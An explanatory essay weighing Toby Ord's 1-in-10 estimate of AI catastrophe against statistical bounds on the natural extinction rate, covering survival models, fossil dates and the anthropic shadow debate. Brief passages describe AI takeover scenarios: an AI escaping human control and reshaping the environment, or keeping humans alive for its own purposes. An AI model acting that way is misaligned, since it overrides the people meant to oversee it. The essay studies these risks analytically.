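# Natural extinction rates and one-in-ten estimates of AI catastrophe

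## Natural extinction risk, AI risk and the gap between them

Researchers who estimate the probability of human extinction usually separate natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, from human-made risks, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their estimates for the two groups are far apart. Humans have lived among natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, and a species with even a 1% chance of dying out each century would almost certainly not have lasted that long, so the natural risk must be below 1% a century, and probably well below. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000 a century. He gives 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and 1 in 6 for all causes combined.

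A 1 in 10 chance is 1,000 times higher than a 1 in 10,000 chance. A gap that large needs a good reason, but some of it is only apparent, because the published figures do not all measure the same thing over the same length of time.

### Ord's estimates

Ord collects his estimates in a table, whose rows were copied by Aird (2020), who built a public database of such estimates. Each row gives Ord's probability that a particular cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other permanent loss.

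| Cause | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
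| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **All risks** | **1 in 6** |

The human-made rows add up to about 19%, close enough to 1 in 6 given how coarsely Ord rounds, and AI accounts for more than half of that. The other human-made rows total roughly 9%, about 900 times the natural total. Anyone who objects to the AI estimate because it is so much larger than the natural one should also object to the estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks.

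Ord excludes naturally arising pandemics from the total for natural risk, because modern travel and crowding may have changed how easily a disease starts and spreads. The same doubt applies to other natural hazards. *Extinction of the human species*, a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the survival record leaves out how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

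In the table's caption, Ord warns that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower. Elsewhere in the book he asks readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective, and explains that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". A factor of 3 in either direction puts AI risk between about 3% and 30%, and total natural risk between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,300. Across those ranges, AI risk is between about 110 and 9,000 times the natural total.

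Ord treated his estimates even more loosely in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), where he said that his 10% for AI was "not all that different, really, from 2%". Those figures differ by a factor of five, which is outside the margin in the caption. He added that a small amount of new evidence could move the large numbers for uncertain risks the furthest. He did not expect his few pages on each risk to compel readers to accept his figures. He printed the numbers because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or something much higher, and he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject in such terms.

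Ord's 1 in 6 estimate already allows for people recognizing the dangers and acting on them. If humanity mostly carries on ignoring them this century, he guesses the risk is about 1 in 3. He expects warning signs and near misses to prompt a response to AI and engineered pandemics in particular, so his AI estimate presumably includes some of that allowance, though he does not say how much.

Ord's table is best read as his view in about 2019, because he had to finalize the book's text long before it appeared. He points this out in a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, which reviews how four of the biggest risks, including AI, have changed. On whether he is an outlier, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published AI research. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a one in ten chance that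 advanced AI leads to human extinction or something equally bad.

### A yearly figure against a figure for a century

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly probability of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. Starting the record with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the likely upper bound to 1 in 870,000. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI catastrophe covers a century. Comparing it directly with 1 in 870,000 gives a ratio of 87,000, but a factor of 100 in that ratio comes from comparing a century with a year.

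Converting is simple. If the chance of extinction in any one year is *p* and stays constant, the chance of surviving a hundred years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself a hundred times, and the chance of extinction within the century is

1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

When *p* is tiny this is almost exactly 100 × *p*.

| Record of survival | Ceiling per year | Ceiling per century | Ratio of 1 in 10 to the ceiling |
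|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, near certain | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 (0.7%) | 14 |
| *Homo sapiens*, likely | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 (0.11%) | 87 |
| Genus *Homo*, likely | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 (0.011%) | 870 |

These figures are upper limits on natural risk, and the true risk could be anywhere below them. If one accepts the 1 in 10 estimate for AI, the ratios in the last column are therefore minimums. Ord's own figure of 1 in 10,000 is a best guess, just below the lowest of the three limits.

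A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 950 a year, slightly more than the 1 in 1,000 given by simple division, which becomes less accurate as probabilities grow. The risk from AI, however, is not spread evenly. Ord told Wiblin and his colleagues in 2020 that he did not think a catastrophe from AI or engineered disease could really happen the next year, but that it could well happen over the next hundred. A century is therefore a better unit for comparing AI with natural risks such as asteroids, which arrive at a roughly steady rate.

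### Extinction against existential catastrophe

The difference in units can be corrected exactly, but the estimates also cover different outcomes, and arithmetic can't correct for that. The upper limits from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are for extinction only. Ord's AI estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a future in which people survive but no longer have any control over what happens to them.

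Even careful people often confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. Wiblin, reading the table aloud to Ord, described its numbers as chances of human extinction within a hundred years. Ord replied that 1 in 6 was his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, whether because of extinction, irrevocable collapse or something similar. He also dates a catastrophe to the moment when it becomes unavoidable. If warming passed a point of no return this century and people died out two centuries later, he would count that as a catastrophe of this century.

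He went further on AI, saying, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He explained that even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. It could keep people alive to use for its own purposes, with their own future radically curtailed. He still counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins single out loss of control over a highly capable AI system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. Such a system might, for example, reshape the Earth's environment on a large scale and be indifferent to whether humans survive. On their view, most of a 10% risk of AI catastrophe might be a risk of extinction. The share might be much smaller on Ord's view, but he doesn't say how much of his estimate is extinction risk.

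The gap depends heavily on what share of the AI catastrophes Ord has in mind would end in extinction. To take two illustrative fractions, if half would, his figure for extinction by AI would be 1 in 20, or 500 times the natural total. If only a tenth would, it would be 1 in 100, and the gap would be two orders of magnitude instead of three.

The comparison could instead use the risk that nature causes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, not only extinction. Ord's natural total nominally estimates this, since his whole table concerns existential catastrophe. But the evidence for such a low number is the survival of our species, which does not directly show that a natural disaster could never cause an unrecoverable collapse. The broader definition can only raise the natural risk, by an amount nobody has measured.

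Aird warns that most entries within a category of his database are not estimates of exactly the same thing, which is easy to miss when comparing them. For example, the database lists Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 beside a median of 5% from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, who were estimating human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. The 5% covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period, so the two estimates may disagree much less than they seem to, or not at all.

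### Moving from one probability to another

A large gap may remain even when the definitions and periods match. Probability theory has a standard way to describe how evidence should move someone from one estimate to the other. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

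Suppose a risk has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and we then find evidence that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 999, a probability of 10 in 1,009, or about 1 in 100. The danger is still improbable, even though the evidence favours it quite strongly, because its prior was so low.

The same calculation shows why Ord could treat the difference between 2% and 10% as minor. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 is enough to move someone from 2% to 10%, whereas moving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 takes a ratio of about 1,100. Several pieces of evidence could together supply roughly that ratio, since three with a ratio of ten each multiply to 1,000. But the ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and a second argument that mostly restates the first adds very little.

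All of this depends on where the prior comes from. One source is a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a reference class, the set of past cases to which someone compares the new one. The choice of class can matter more than any later step in the estimate. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which Ord quickly reads as a risk below 1 in 2,000 a century. Cities, writing and law go back only about 50 centuries, for which he gives an equivalent figure of 2%. For the couple of centuries since the industrial revolution, the figure is 50%, which rules out almost nothing. Another possible reference class is species that had to share the planet with a more intelligent one. Ord has this kind of comparison in mind when he mentions blackbirds and orangutans, whose fate now depends largely on humans.

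He reached 1 in 10 by multiplying a chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives this century by a chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He based neither on the natural rate or the survival record. He also told his interviewers that he saw no reason to begin from a tiny probability and demand proof before raising it. A critic may reply that a claim without precedent should have to meet that standard. It remains open what argument, if any, could justify moving from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. It is also unclear whether the natural rate is the right starting point for AI, or whether the two numbers are answers to separate questions, in which case there is no move to justify.

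## How to bound the natural extinction rate from human survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bound the natural extinction rate from how long humans have survived, which reflects every natural cause, known or not. The rate can't be calculated from past extinctions of *Homo sapiens*, because there are none. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, doesn't work well either, because the list may leave out hazards nobody has noticed yet.

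In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord gives a quick argument against a natural extinction risk of 1% a century. In numbers, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at that risk is 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion.

Lower risks are harder to exclude. At 0.5% a century the chance of surviving this long is about 1 in 23,000, at 0.1% it is 13.5%, and at 0.01% it is 82%. At around 0.1%, survival no longer looks extraordinarily lucky. Ord gave a similar bound in a 2015 talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, where he put the natural risk below 1% a century and probably below 0.1%.

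### The survival model

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do the same sum in continuous time. They assume a constant extinction rate per year, which they write as μ (the Greek letter mu). The chance that humanity survives for at least *t* years is then

e^(−μ*t*),

where e is the constant 2.718. A risk of 1% a century is a μ of 0.0001 a year. Over 200,000 years this gives e^(−20), which is again about 2 in a billion.

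They assume a constant rate because a fixed risk over time describes the lifespans of many groups of species in the fossil record fairly well. They also assume that natural hazards are no more dangerous to people now than they were to early humans. Technology, a wide geographic range and a large population have probably reduced some of the dangers, but the estimate leaves this out because it is meant as an upper limit. At this stage they also take the record of human survival at face value, and they model separately the survivorship bias that arises because only survivors can look back on it.

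The formula gives the chance of survival at a given rate. To infer the rate from the survival instead, statisticians use the likelihood of a rate, which is the probability of the observed survival if that rate were the true one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide each rate's likelihood by that of a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year, at which humans would have a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Because 99.8% is so close to 1, the result, called the relative likelihood, is practically the same as e^(−μ*t*).

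### The bounds, worked by hand

The rate μ with a relative likelihood of one in ten satisfies e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1. Taking natural logarithms gives μ × 200,000 = 2.303, so μ is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year. The paper's table rounds this to 1.2 × 10^−5, which gives 1 in 83,000 when inverted.

For a relative likelihood of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.816. Dividing by 200,000 gives 0.0000691, or about 1 in 14,500 a year, which the authors round to 1 in 14,000. Per century the two limits are 1 in 870 and 1 in 145. (Starting from the rounded 1 in 14,000 gives 1 in 140.)

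The same division works for any record. In the table below, the "likely" limits have a relative likelihood of one in ten, and the "near-certain" limits have a relative likelihood of one in a million.

| Start of the record | Years | Likely limit, per year | Likely limit, per century | Near-certain limit, per year | Near-certain limit, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omo Kibish fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 145 |
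| Jebel Irhoud fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 22,800 | 1 in 228 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 42,600 | 1 in 426 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 145,000 | 1 in 1,450 |

Doubling the length of the survival record halves the upper limit on the extinction rate. The limit depends only logarithmically on the standard of proof, so making the test 100,000 times stricter, from one in ten to one in a million, raises the limit only sixfold. The choice of starting date can change the limit by a factor of ten.

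### When the record starts

Researchers have revised several of these dates since 2019. The 200,000-year row depends on Omo I, human remains from Omo Kibish in southern Ethiopia, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took to be about 195,000 years old. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (2022), Vidal, Lane and colleagues studied a thick layer of volcanic ash just above where the bones were found. The ash is too fine to date directly, so they matched the chemistry of its glass to an eruption of Shala, a volcano about 350 km away, and dated crystals from the deposits there to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000.

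The ash fell after the bones were in the ground, so 233,000 years is a minimum age, and there is no reliable maximum yet. Using 233,000 years instead of 200,000 lowers the likely limit to about 1 in 1,010 a century and the near-certain limit to 1 in 169. Even the low end of the margin of error, 211,000 years, is longer than the record in the first row, so that row now looks slightly cautious.

The fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco are older, at 315,000 ± 34,000 years, but whether they belong to *Homo sapiens* is partly a matter of definition. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* describes faces, jaws and teeth like those of modern humans, but a more primitive braincase. For bounding the extinction rate, their classification matters less than whether they were about as vulnerable to natural hazards as later humans, and braincase shape is weak evidence about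 that.

The date of the split from the Neanderthals is even less certain. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) cites ancient DNA that puts the last common ancestor of living humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans (an extinct sister group of the Neanderthals) between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. It also describes fossils from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, whose anatomy places them close to that split. Across the DNA range, the likely limit runs from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 3,300 a century. The 588,000 years used in the table is towards the cautious end of that range.

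A 2025 study of a skull found at Yunxian in central China gave a much older date. The researchers digitally reconstructed the distorted skull and concluded that it was an early member of the *Homo longi* group, which probably includes the Denisovans. They estimated that the *longi* and *sapiens* lines split about 1.32 million years ago and that the *sapiens* group originated about 1.02 million years ago (Science Chronicle, 2025). The Neanderthal line branched off earlier, about 1.38 million years ago, according to Bower's *An ancient Chinese skull might change how we see our human roots*.

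If humans could count 1.02 million years of survival, the likely limit would fall to about 1 in 4,400 a century. But the claim is contested. Chris Stringer, a palaeoanthropologist at London's Natural History Museum who worked on the study, told Davis in *Origin of our own species pushed back by half a million years* that some people probably wouldn't accept it. He also said the team still had to check its suggestion that the lineage began in Eurasia against African fossils of the same age.

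The skull's age came into question a few months later. The oldest published date had been about 1.1 million years, according to the University of Hawaii (2026). Tu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The oldest in situ Homo erectus crania in eastern Asia*, dated the skulls from the site to about 1.77 million years ago and classed them as *Homo erectus*. They measured two radioactive isotopes in buried quartz to estimate how long ago the grains were last exposed to cosmic rays. Stringer objected in Live Science's *'Absolute surprise'* that such an age would be badly out of line with the other fossils, and asked for further dating work.

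The two results are hard to combine. The 2025 team's method uses fossil ages as inputs, so a skull some 700,000 years older could change the dates it produces. If the skull is *Homo erectus*, it is also much weaker evidence about when the *sapiens* line began. Until specialists agree on both its age and its species, 1.02 million years isn't a sound basis for a limit. The older rows of the table don't depend on the outcome.

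*An identity for the inscrutable Homo habilis*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the fossils of *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest species in the genus *Homo*, may not belong there. Removing them would change little, because *Homo erectus* appears around two million years ago. Bae thinks *Homo erectus* may have originated about 2.6 million years ago, which would give a likely limit of about 1 in 11,300 a century.

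A more serious weakness is that the genus has contained several species, some alive at the same time. A disaster that destroyed one species while another survived would leave the two-million-year record unbroken. Only one species is left now, so the genus record could make the risk to *Homo sapiens* look lower than it is. On the other hand, people today are far more numerous and widespread than any earlier species was. I would rely less on the genus figure than on the first two rows, though it is a useful indication of where the true rate may lie.

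### If the rate has changed

The constant rate is a simplification, and the bound holds without it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a general form in which the rate can vary from year to year. The chance of surviving then depends only on the average rate over the whole period, so the limits in the table apply to that average.

If the rate has fallen, the limit on today's rate is tighter than the one in the table. Suppose the yearly risk was three times as high in humanity's first 100,000 years as in its second. An average of 1 in 87,000 then means a rate of 1 in 174,000 in the later period.

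Long survival can't rule out a recent rise in the extinction rate. If the rate had been close to zero until 10,000 years ago and then jumped, it could have been as high as 1 in 4,300 a year since then, or about 2.3% a century, with the same relative likelihood of one in ten. The bound on the present rate therefore needs the separate assumption that natural hazards have not become more dangerous, and it does not by itself cover risks that humans have only recently created.

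### From a relative likelihood to a probability

A relative likelihood of one in ten for an extinction rate means that the record of human survival is ten times less probable at that rate than at a rate near zero. It is not a 10% chance that the true rate is that high, because calculating that chance also requires a prior.

The simplest case has only two candidates, a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year and the near-zero rate. Someone who starts out thinking them equally probable has odds of 1 to 1 on the higher rate. The survival record multiplies those odds by a tenth, giving 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Someone who starts out 99% sure of the higher rate has odds of 99 to 1, which become 9.9 to 1, so they are still about 91% sure of it.

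The stricter limit is much harder to reject. If the higher candidate rate is 1 in 14,500 a year, someone who starts out 99% sure of it ends up giving it about a 1 in 10,000 chance after accounting for how long humans have survived. This is why it helps to have a near-certain limit as well as a likely one.

The rate could take any value, so the prior has to cover a range. One option is a flat prior, which treats equal intervals of the rate as equally probable. With this prior, the chance that the rate exceeds some value μ is e^(−μ*t*), which equals the relative likelihood. In that special case, there is a 10% chance that the natural rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year.

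A flat prior is quite pessimistic, though. Over the range for which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate likelihoods, 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 a year, it puts about 90% of the probability on rates above 1 in 100,000. People who don't know a quantity's order of magnitude often give each factor of ten the same probability instead. With that prior over the same range, the chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 falls to about 0.6%.

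### Why Ord's estimate is lower than the bound

Survival is most probable when the natural rate is zero, so the record alone can set an upper limit but can't supply a best estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. After 200,000 years of survival, a flat prior gives an average natural risk of 1 in 2,000 a century, the same figure Ord gets by counting centuries. The prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten gives about 1 in 11,000. Extending that prior down to 1 in 10 billion a year lowers the average to about 1 in 20,000 a century.

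Ord's 1 in 10,000 is in the middle of these results, although they are illustrations and not his method. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the natural total in his table. At 1 in 10,000 a century, humans would have had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so our species' survival is no reason to think the figure too low or too high. The chance of lasting two million years would be about 13.5%, so the figure looks a little high if we count the survival of the whole genus.

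### Gott's argument from the present age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same 200,000 years differently. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumes only that the reader is a random intelligent observer, with no special place in the history of the species. There is then a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of that history has passed, which would make the future between 39 times and one thirty-ninth as long as the past.

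Gott (1993) estimates that a species 200,000 years old will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, for a total lifespan of 205,000 to 8 million years. He notes that a better estimate of the species' age can replace the old one. With the new minimum age for Omo I, the estimate of our species' remaining time becomes roughly 6,000 to 9.1 million years.

Gott thinks the result is plausible because it resembles what happened to other species. In PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, he compares it with an average of two million years for mammals, 1.6 million for *Homo erectus* and 300,000 for the Neanderthals. He has also applied the rule to human spaceflight. In *Space Longevity*, he recalls predicting, when spaceflight was 32 years old, that it would last between 10 months and 1,248 more years. It has passed the lower limit, but that is a weak test because the rule gave it a 97.5% chance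 of doing so.

Under Gott's rule, the chance that humanity's future will be more than *Y* times as long as its past is 1/(1 + *Y*). The exponential survival model with a flat prior over extinction rates gives the same formula. For the next century, *Y* is 1/2,000, so both give a 1 in 2,001 chance of extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider only natural causes, whereas Gott's rule takes no account of causes, so its 1 in 2,001 includes nuclear war and AI as well as asteroids. That figure is incompatible with a 1 in 10 risk of extinction from AI this century. But the rule assumes that the present is an ordinary moment in human history, which people who worry about new technology dispute.

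Gott's rule also gives poor answers where better information exists. It would give a woman on her hundredth birthday an even chance of reaching two hundred, which we know is wrong from records of how long people live. Gott's defenders reply that the rule is meant for cases without such records. According to the New York Times' *A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization* (2007), the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland reviewed the criticisms and concluded that Gott had found a useful tool for difficult problems, such as forecasting doomsday with no data from other planets.

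Even then, the answer depends as heavily on the age used in the formula as Ord's counts of centuries do. Counting from the industrial revolution, about 200 years ago, raises the risk for the next century to 33%.

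## How to check the bound for bias and against other records

Only a species that has survived can measure how long it has existed. Humanity's record of 200,000 years might therefore reflect a low extinction rate, or a high rate and a lot of luck. Some researchers have modelled how far this survivorship bias could distort the bound, and others have compared the bound with records that would look much the same if humans had never existed.

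### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented their own existence. The shadow is the set of past events that no observer could find in the geological record, because no observers would exist after them.

Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humans survive it. Of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption, and humans would survive on all of them. The other 50 would have an eruption, and humans would survive on only 5. That leaves 55 planets with people, and only 5 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the share that survivors would find.

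If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. When a disaster is always fatal, every planet with observers has a clean record, however common the disaster is. Ćirković and colleagues write that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. Human extinction is fatal by definition, so on this argument we could learn nothing about the natural rate from 200,000 years of survival.

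They think the problem affects some hazards more than others. It applies to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are quite uncertain, and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit all three conditions. Asteroids fit less well, because astronomers can now count them with telescopes. Estimates of the chance of a collision with a passing star hardly depend on Earth's history, since we can base them on the stars around us.

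### How long it takes to produce observers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could affect their own bound. They supposed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, some further step, such as language, writing or science, had to happen before anyone could study the species' past. They called reaching this step "observerhood". They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only the histories in which humans survived long enough to reach observerhood.

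The result depends on how the waiting time for that step behaves, so they tried four versions:

- a single chance event with a constant rate
- a single event that becomes more likely over time, for example as the population grows
- several chance events that have to happen in sequence
- a fixed waiting time with no element of chance

In the first version, the correction is small. If the expected wait is very long, the relative likelihood of a rate μ changes from e^(−μ*t*) to (1 + μ*t*)e^(−μ*t*), and the limits rise to the values in the last row of this table.

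| Expected wait for observers | Likely limit, per year | Likely limit, per century | Near-certain limit, per year | Near-certain limit, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 145 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 136 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 123 |
| Far longer than 200,000 years | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 120 |

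Even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the likely limit rises by a factor of only 1.7 and the near-certain limit by 1.2.

The correction is small because high extinction rates leave survivors with short histories. Suppose a species would typically last only 1,000 years but need a million years to develop science. Almost every such species dies out first, and the few that succeed do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average. Scientists who look back on 200,000 years of survival are therefore very unlikely to belong to a species with that extinction rate.

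The versions with an increasing rate or several steps behave the same way as long as early success remains possible. If two steps are needed instead of one, the lucky survivors in this example have survived for about 2,000 years.

The result is different if observers always take exactly τ years to appear. Every observer then finds at least τ years of survival, whatever the extinction rate, so only the time since then counts as evidence. The relative likelihood becomes e^(−μ(*t* − τ)). With a fixed wait of 100,000 years, half the record counts, and the limits double. With a wait of 195,000 years, only 5,000 years count, and the likely limit rises to about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. With a wait of the full 200,000 years, the record sets no limit.

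Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, they put the chance of humans lasting 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, although their formula gives about 1 in 485 million. If we explain our survival by that much luck, we should also consider the chance of a species developing science within its first 10,000 years. About 37% of species would last that long at this extinction rate. Species that developed science that early would therefore outnumber those that took 200,000 years, unless the chance of developing it so quickly were below about 1 in 180 million. They agree that early science is very improbable, but they think it would be exceptionally overconfident to put the odds that low.

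The bias can also be severe without a strictly fixed wait. In the version where observers become more likely to arise over time, that rate has to climb very steeply for a typical observer to find 200,000 years of survival when extinction is nearly certain. With a rate that steep, fewer than one in a trillion of the lineages that survive to become observers would do so within 10,000 years, and only about 1% within 100,000 years.

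The paper cites the uneven spread of modern behaviour as evidence that the timing was not fixed. Symbolic art and finely made tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of them in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, it seems possible that everything that followed could have started earlier. This evidence is indirect, because making art is very different from dating fossils, but it does count against a rigid timetable.

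### The age of the Earth as a check

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already used the same reasoning on a larger scale in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They wanted to know how often planets are wiped out by events such as a collapse of the vacuum of space, which would destroy everything it reached. They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years could not settle this, because observers always find themselves on planets that have survived.

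They looked at when the Earth formed instead. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that the average time between these disasters is more than 1.1 billion years, and with 95% confidence that it is more than 2.5 billion. The calculation does not depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that time cancels out.

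The limit of about one in a billion a year is far tighter than anything we can get from human survival, but it covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet. It excludes disasters that depend on human technology, as well as an eruption that killed every human but left the rest of the biosphere to recover. The limit shows that we don't owe our existence to extreme luck in escaping sterilising events, but it doesn't change our estimate of most of the natural risk to humans.

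### Is there a bias at all?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this idea. He argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had different evidence. In his view, the long survival of life is evidence that potentially fatal disasters are rare. Historical frequencies do look misleadingly low once we take that survival for granted, but the evidence from survival cancels out this effect.

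The factor of 5.5 comes from starting with the true probability and working out what record survivors will find. People estimating risk have to work in the opposite direction, from the record to the probability. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humans survived. That record is 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11 as it is if the chance is 1 in 2. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption appears in both calculations and cancels out. The record therefore supports 1 in 11, the same estimate a simple count of eruptions gives.

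To show how survivorship bias differs, Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that isn't evidence about the diet either way, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The dispute is mainly about which of these cases is more like humanity's.

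Thomas argues that our position is like that of a Martian who faces no volcanic risk and studies Earth from a distance. She could have found that humans were extinct, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence. An Earthling living at the same time knows everything she knows, except that he knows he is the Earthling and she knows she is the Martian. That difference has no further bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same estimate.

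He applies the same argument to the four models. They take the arrival of observers as given and count only the additional evidence from the length of the record. But humans lasting long enough to become observers is also evidence against high extinction rates. When he includes all the evidence, the likelihood is e^(−μ*t*) multiplied by the chance that observers appear within 200,000 years if the species survives. That chance does not depend on the extinction rate, so the original limits still hold, even with a fixed waiting time. If he is right, the bias does not exist, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their first table.

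### Replies to Thomas

The disagreement depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two main theories. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains support if it makes your existence more likely, which tends to favour worlds with many people. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from some population of observers. This second theory needs a rule for who belongs to that population, and people don't agree on one.

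In comments on a forum post with the same title as Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), several readers tested his conclusion against these theories. One of them, Trammell, compared two hypotheses that were equally probable at the start, a 50% risk of extinction per period and a 10% risk. Under both theories, someone alive in the second of two periods should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%, so survival counts as evidence of lower risk.

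Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the theories give different estimates if there is more than one inhabited planet. With two planets, the self-sampling assumption gives about 38.5%, while the self-indication assumption still gives about 36%. Trammell replied that the difference comes from the doomsday argument, a separate argument that favours worlds with fewer people in total, and that survival still lowers the estimate. Finnveden found this convincing. The effect is small with two planets, and he thought it would not become very large even with many.

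Will Howard raised a more practical objection. He imagined a player who survives many rounds of a game in which drawing a red ball means death, and who must then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk. Only survivors get to make this choice, so he thought their evidence would predictably mislead them. He withdrew the objection after a discussion with Finnveden and a computer simulation of the game. Many players survive that long because the risk is low, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning accounts for exactly how many.

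The anthropic shadow would hold in full under a theory that fixes the time at which you live and then considers only the worlds where someone is alive at that time. Survival would then not lower the estimate of extinction risk at all, and the bound on natural extinction would disappear. Trammell does not think anyone endorses this theory. Finnveden suggested that it could be a form of the self-sampling assumption in which you compare yourself only with people at the same stage of history, but called that a wild choice. Brewer and colleagues argue from a different starting point that the choice of population should not affect substantive conclusions, as long as the population is large enough for the question.

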